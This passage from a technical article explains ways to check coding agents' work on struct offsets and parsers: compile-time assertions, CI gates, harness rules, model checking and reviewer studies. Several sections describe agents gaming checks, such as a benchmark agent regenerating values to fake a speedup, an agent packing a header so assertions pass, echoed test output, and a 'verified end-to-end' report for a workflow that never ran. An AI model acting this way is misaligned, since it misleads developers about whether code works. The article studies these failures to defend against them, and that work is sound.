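               "VALUE_OFFSET does not match sample.h");
_Static_assert(sizeof(struct sample) == RECORD_SIZE,
               "RECORD_SIZE does not match sample.h");
```

On 64-bit x86 Linux, `value` is at byte 16 and a record takes 32 bytes, so both assertions fail and the compiler prints their messages. Without the assertions, the program would compile, and the parser would return a number close to zero. The table shows the result of the first assertion for three possible values of `VALUE_OFFSET`.

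| `VALUE_OFFSET` | 64-bit x86 Linux | 32-bit x86 Linux | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Stops the build | Stops the build | Compiles |
| 12 | Stops the build | Compiles | Stops the build |
| 16 | Compiles | Stops the build | Stops the build |

Each offset passes the assertion in exactly one build, so a wrong offset can pass only if the agent compiles for the wrong target. The assertion also keeps working after the agent has finished, so the next build fails if a new library version inserts a field that moves `value`.

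The parser has to use the constant, though. A correct `VALUE_OFFSET` has no effect if the code that reads the record still contains a bare 6. Each field that the parser reads also needs its own assertion. If a new version of the header swapped `tag` and `flag`, which are both one byte long, assertions on the offset of `value` and the total size would still pass.

### A compile-and-test gate

A C compiler does not check a parser written in Python. A project can instead use a gate, a script that a server runs before it accepts a change. Suppose `print_layout.c` is the short program that prints the offsets for `layout.py`, and `known_record.bin` is a record from the real logger in which `value` is 0.1. The gate could be:

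```
set -e
gcc $TARGET_FLAGS -o print_layout print_layout.c
./print_layout | diff - layout.py
python3 test_parser.py known_record.bin
```

If the agent has typed `VALUE_OFFSET = 6` into `layout.py`, `diff` prints the two differing lines and the script stops. The last line is the more independent check because the record came from the right machine, while `TARGET_FLAGS` may describe the wrong one.

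Agents usually write and run their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens without enforced checks. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 coding requests. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, but the agent never learned whether it had passed.

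The ten agents in the study completed 66 to 84% of the individual requests in these chains. On average, their final code passed all the tests in only 51% of the chains. Agents finished only 39% of attempts without missing a request or breaking something that had worked. They typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

One unnoticed mistake also made the next one more likely. After a single such mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling. The mistake does not explain all of this rise, because the requests that followed one were harder than average. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had the agents attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the correct code than on the faulty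 code, depending on the model.

The agents' programming style did not cause their worse results on their own code. When all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of one point.

A wrong offset could spread in the same way. If the first request produces a parser that wrongly reads `value` from byte 6, the daily average, alarm and chart added by later requests will all use the wrong numbers. The agent might set the alarm's threshold to fit those numbers. This is an extrapolation, since the benchmark contains only Python projects, many of them small, and models wrote the request descriptions.

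### A rule in the harness

The harness carries out an agent's tool calls, so it can also refuse one. A rule for offsets could work as follows:

1. When an edit adds an offset, a structure size or a register address as a number, the harness looks for a measuring command attached to it.
2. The harness runs that command itself, with the target's settings, and compares the output with the number.
3. If the two differ, or if there is no command, the harness rejects the edit and names the value.
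4. Before it releases the final report, the harness checks that every claimed test matches a run in the session record.

The harness should run the command itself, because an agent could attach old output or print the expected number with `echo`. The fourth step would have blocked the "verified end-to-end" report, because the workflow had never run. The rule also needs an exception for labelled assumptions, since an agent without a compiler for the target would otherwise have to stop or invent evidence.

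Cuadron and Gupta tested the shortest possible rejection, not a rule of this kind. After each failed request, the agent received one message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Agents repaired 28 to 60% of the newly failing tests after the message, compared with 8 to 30% when they went on to the next request without it. They did no worse on later requests when working from repaired code than from code that had been right from the start.

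The researchers also tried a fresh start without the message, which did not help. The improvement therefore came from telling the model that something was wrong, and more information helped more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without details. A rule for offsets can be even more specific because the compiler supplies the right answer, so a message such as "`value` is at byte 16, not 6" leaves the model little to investigate.

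The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. A gate should therefore rerun every check after a repair, not only the one that failed.

False alarms did surprisingly little damage. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left it correct. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of all correct submissions erased most of the gain from enforcement.

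### Making the agent's assumptions testable

A developer can also require an agent to write down its assumptions in a form that software can test. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, examined this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. Four versions of an agent played the same 25 public games:

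- The text version described its theory of the game's rules in prose.
- The program version also had to maintain the theory as a working simulation.
- The simplified version received regular prompts to simplify that simulation.
- The tested version had instructions to make the simulation reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and it received programs that compared the two.

All four could write and run code at any time. Scores have a maximum of 100 and depend on how many levels an agent completed and how many actions it needed compared with people.

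| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The tested version scored highest in every row, beating the next best by 0.6 to 6.8 points. Weighted by price, it used 1.82 to 3.26 times as many tokens as the text version. Writing the theory as a program did not reliably improve scores by itself, since the program version scored below the text version in three of the four rows. In a later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the tested version scored 98.8 and the text version 96.0, but the tested version's token cost was more than three times as high.

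This is only indirect evidence about enforcement. The agent was instructed to run the comparison programs, but the software around it did not force it to. The tested version also received a fixed program structure and other tools, so the comparisons may not account for its whole lead. Each agent played each game once, and the results could vary widely. On one game, the tested version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 at the higher effort, while the text version scored 90.6.

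The experiment also shows the limits of testing against past data. A simulation that matches every recorded screen can still be wrong about a move nobody has tried. Similarly, a parser that reads every saved record correctly may fail on a file from another build.

### Model checking

A bounded model checker examines every way a program can run within a set number of steps. It returns either an example of a failure or a proof that none exists within that limit. The checker needs explicit conditions to prove, but most code does not state them. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which language models propose the missing conditions and an existing checker tests them.

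In one example, a function called `read_u32` reads four bytes from an address without checking how much data is there. An agent first proposes that the address must not be null. The checker finds a counterexample, a non-null address with fewer than four readable bytes after it. None of the callers in the project passes such an address, so the agent tightens the condition to require at least four readable bytes. The checker then proves that the function is safe under this condition, and the system checks that its callers meet it.

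Tightening a condition on a function's inputs can also hide a bug, because it may exclude the ones that cause the failure. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a tighter condition only after a solver has tested it against the places where the program calls the function. In one experiment, the system rejected 95 such changes in 611 rounds.

Sun and colleagues tested BMC-Agent on 29 Linux driver tasks, each with a known error that the program could reach. The checker found 10 errors on its own and 18 when the agents directed it. On 27 easier tasks, the agents made no difference. The researchers also examined 600 functions of VibeOS, a small operating system that its developers wrote with substantial help from language models. BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. Each function took about 85 seconds and cost an estimated $0.15, although the researchers had usage records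 for only 43% of the model calls. Linux maintainers have accepted 14 fixes based on the system's findings, mostly for drivers that mishandled clocks or power states.

A standard memory-safety check would not catch the parser's wrong offset, because an eight-byte read at byte 6 stays inside the 32-byte record. It could catch a read at byte 26, which would run past the end. To catch the wrong offset of 6, someone has to add the condition that the parser returns the number the logger stored.

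Like the one-line assertion, the model checker needs the correct sizes for the target's types. Sun and colleagues used 64-bit settings for the easier tasks and 32-bit settings for the drivers. With the wrong settings, a model checker can prove that a parser works for a layout the user doesn't have.

### Checking the model's reasoning

The approach that takes the most work is to check the model's explanation itself. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a model first answers a question about code and explains its answer. Another model call translates the explanation into simple logical facts, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 375". A logic program then tests whether those facts support the conclusion.

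The researchers first used 20 bugs in which a program read a variable before giving it a value. The model explained each bug five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The formal check confirmed only 18 of these, because the translation often left out facts from the explanation. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the results, the check confirmed 36 explanations, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

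The check never confirmed an invalid explanation, so a "yes" was reliable. Otherwise it returned "don't know", including for 52 of the 88 valid explanations. A harness that blocked every unconfirmed explanation would have blocked those 52 as well.

In the other task, the model judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the formal check caught 6 of these errors. In one of them, the model wrongly assumed that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites because their names followed a common convention. It repeated the mistake even when it could see both definitions. The formal check treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the claim.

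The result of 6 out of 8 is weaker than it looks. In all six cases, the model had declared non-equivalent programs equivalent, so a checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. That checker would have been wrong on 8 of the 20 pairs, while the real checker was wrong on 5. On 3 of those 5, the real checker contradicted a correct answer from the model.

Sistla and colleagues also leave comparing the extracted facts with the code for later work. Suppose a model writes, "Six bytes come before `value` and the structure is packed, so `value` is at byte 6," but the structure is not packed. The reasoning is still valid, so a check of the logic alone would confirm the answer. For offsets, it is simpler to use the compiler. Formal checks of reasoning are more promising for questions that can't be answered by running a single command, such as whether two programs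 always behave the same.

### Rereading an answer and outside feedback

Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that the models of the time rarely improved their reasoning by looking over their answers without outside information, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Such a review takes less effort than a check with outside tools. In *CRITIC*, published the same year, Gou and colleagues had models check their answers with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and then revise them. This improved results on both factual questions and mathematics.

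Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have trouble recognising wrong code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows five of the ten.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
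|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong and correct implementations at almost the same rate, 40.4% and 41.6%. It looks like the strictest reviewer only because it rejected most code of either kind. Several models also accepted their own wrong implementations more often than those by other models. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own and 37 to 52% of the others', while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'.

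These figures probably overstate how often a reviewer would miss an ordinary bug. An agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so the most obvious mistakes were gone. But this is also when a developer would want a review.

The reviewers could run code, so a lack of tools does not explain why only 2 to 13% of their test suites failed on the wrong version and passed on the correct one. They had to work out what the code should do from the written request, which a reviewer can misread in the same way as the author. Offsets are easier to check because the compiler's output does not depend on how anyone reads the request. A reviewer that prints the layout from the right build adds new evidence, but one that adds up the field sizes again may just get 6 again.

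### What can a check miss?

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that can let faulty software pass a check. The table shows how they apply to the parser.

| Gap | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The stated requirements leave out something the users want | The request says "read the log files" but does not mention old files from 32-bit machines |
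| Model gap | The assumed conditions differ from the real ones | The gate compiles for 64-bit Linux, but the logger runs on a 32-bit board |
| Evaluation gap | The check misses a violation of the stated requirements under the assumed conditions | `value` is 0 in every test record |

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap, but it doesn't address the other two. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify those as closed, because people's wishes and the world keep changing. They make an exception for narrow, fixed problems, such as whether an 8-bit adder gives the right sum for every pair of inputs. Finding the offset of one field in one identified build is about as narrow. But no assertion in the parser can establish which build wrote the user's file, because that is a fact about the world.

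#### The check may share the agent's assumption

If an agent wrongly believes that the logger is a 64-bit program, its assertion, test file and parser can agree with one another and still be wrong. Adding reviewers may not help, because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, reviewers who rely on the same documents and assumptions can overlook the same omission.

The remedy is to take at least one part of the check from a source other than the agent, such as a record from the real logger. A user can also set the compiler and its flags in the gate's configuration, so that the agent does not choose them.

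#### The check may cover the wrong case

A test can miss a wrong offset if the record's `value` is 0, so the gate above uses a record with 0.1. A test on one build also doesn't check the offsets on other builds. For a driver that supports twenty kernel configurations, the gate has to build all twenty or use a mechanism such as CO-RE that looks up the offset on each machine.

#### The agent may satisfy the check and miss its purpose

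Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them later. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. Its program regenerated the values on request instead of storing them, which worked because the benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern.

An agent could defeat the static assertion in a similar way. If it has written 6 and the build stops, it could add `#pragma pack(1)` to `sample.h` instead of correcting the number. This packs the structure so that `value` is at byte 6, and both assertions pass. The existing log files still have `value` at byte 16, so the parser still misreads them. If the logger uses the same header, its next version will also write files in a new format that older tools cannot read.

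An agent might pack the structure without intending to cheat, since packing is a common way to make the numbers match. The project can guard against this by keeping the header, the assertions and the gate's script where the agent cannot change them without approval. A test that reads an existing log file would also fail after the change, because the logger wrote that file with the old layout.

#### The check may cost more than the error

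The earlier rule for when to measure, p × L > c, also works for a check that costs c, with two additions. The check may catch only a share d of the wrong values, and it may block a share f of the correct ones. If each false alarm costs r, the check pays off when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r.

Suppose 5% of guessed offsets are wrong and each error takes an hour to debug. An assertion that takes 60 seconds to write, catches 90% of wrong values and causes no false alarms would save an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 3,600 = 162 seconds of debugging per offset. A developer who spent two hours setting up a model checker instead would lose time, unless it also covered much other code.

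False alarms can be a bigger burden than the computation. The VibeOS run produced 43 reports, of which reviewers confirmed 21. If each report took 15 minutes to review, the reviewers would spend almost 11 hours, or about half an hour per confirmed bug. That is little time for an operating system that many people use, but a hobbyist might prefer to wait until a bug causes a crash.

A script that reads one file once may not even need an assertion if the user knows what the numbers should look like and will see them immediately. But if code writes to a device and a wrong register address can destroy a $2,000 board, a 1% chance of error means an average loss of $20 every time someone runs the code on a new board. That may justify spending an afternoon testing the code on a spare board.
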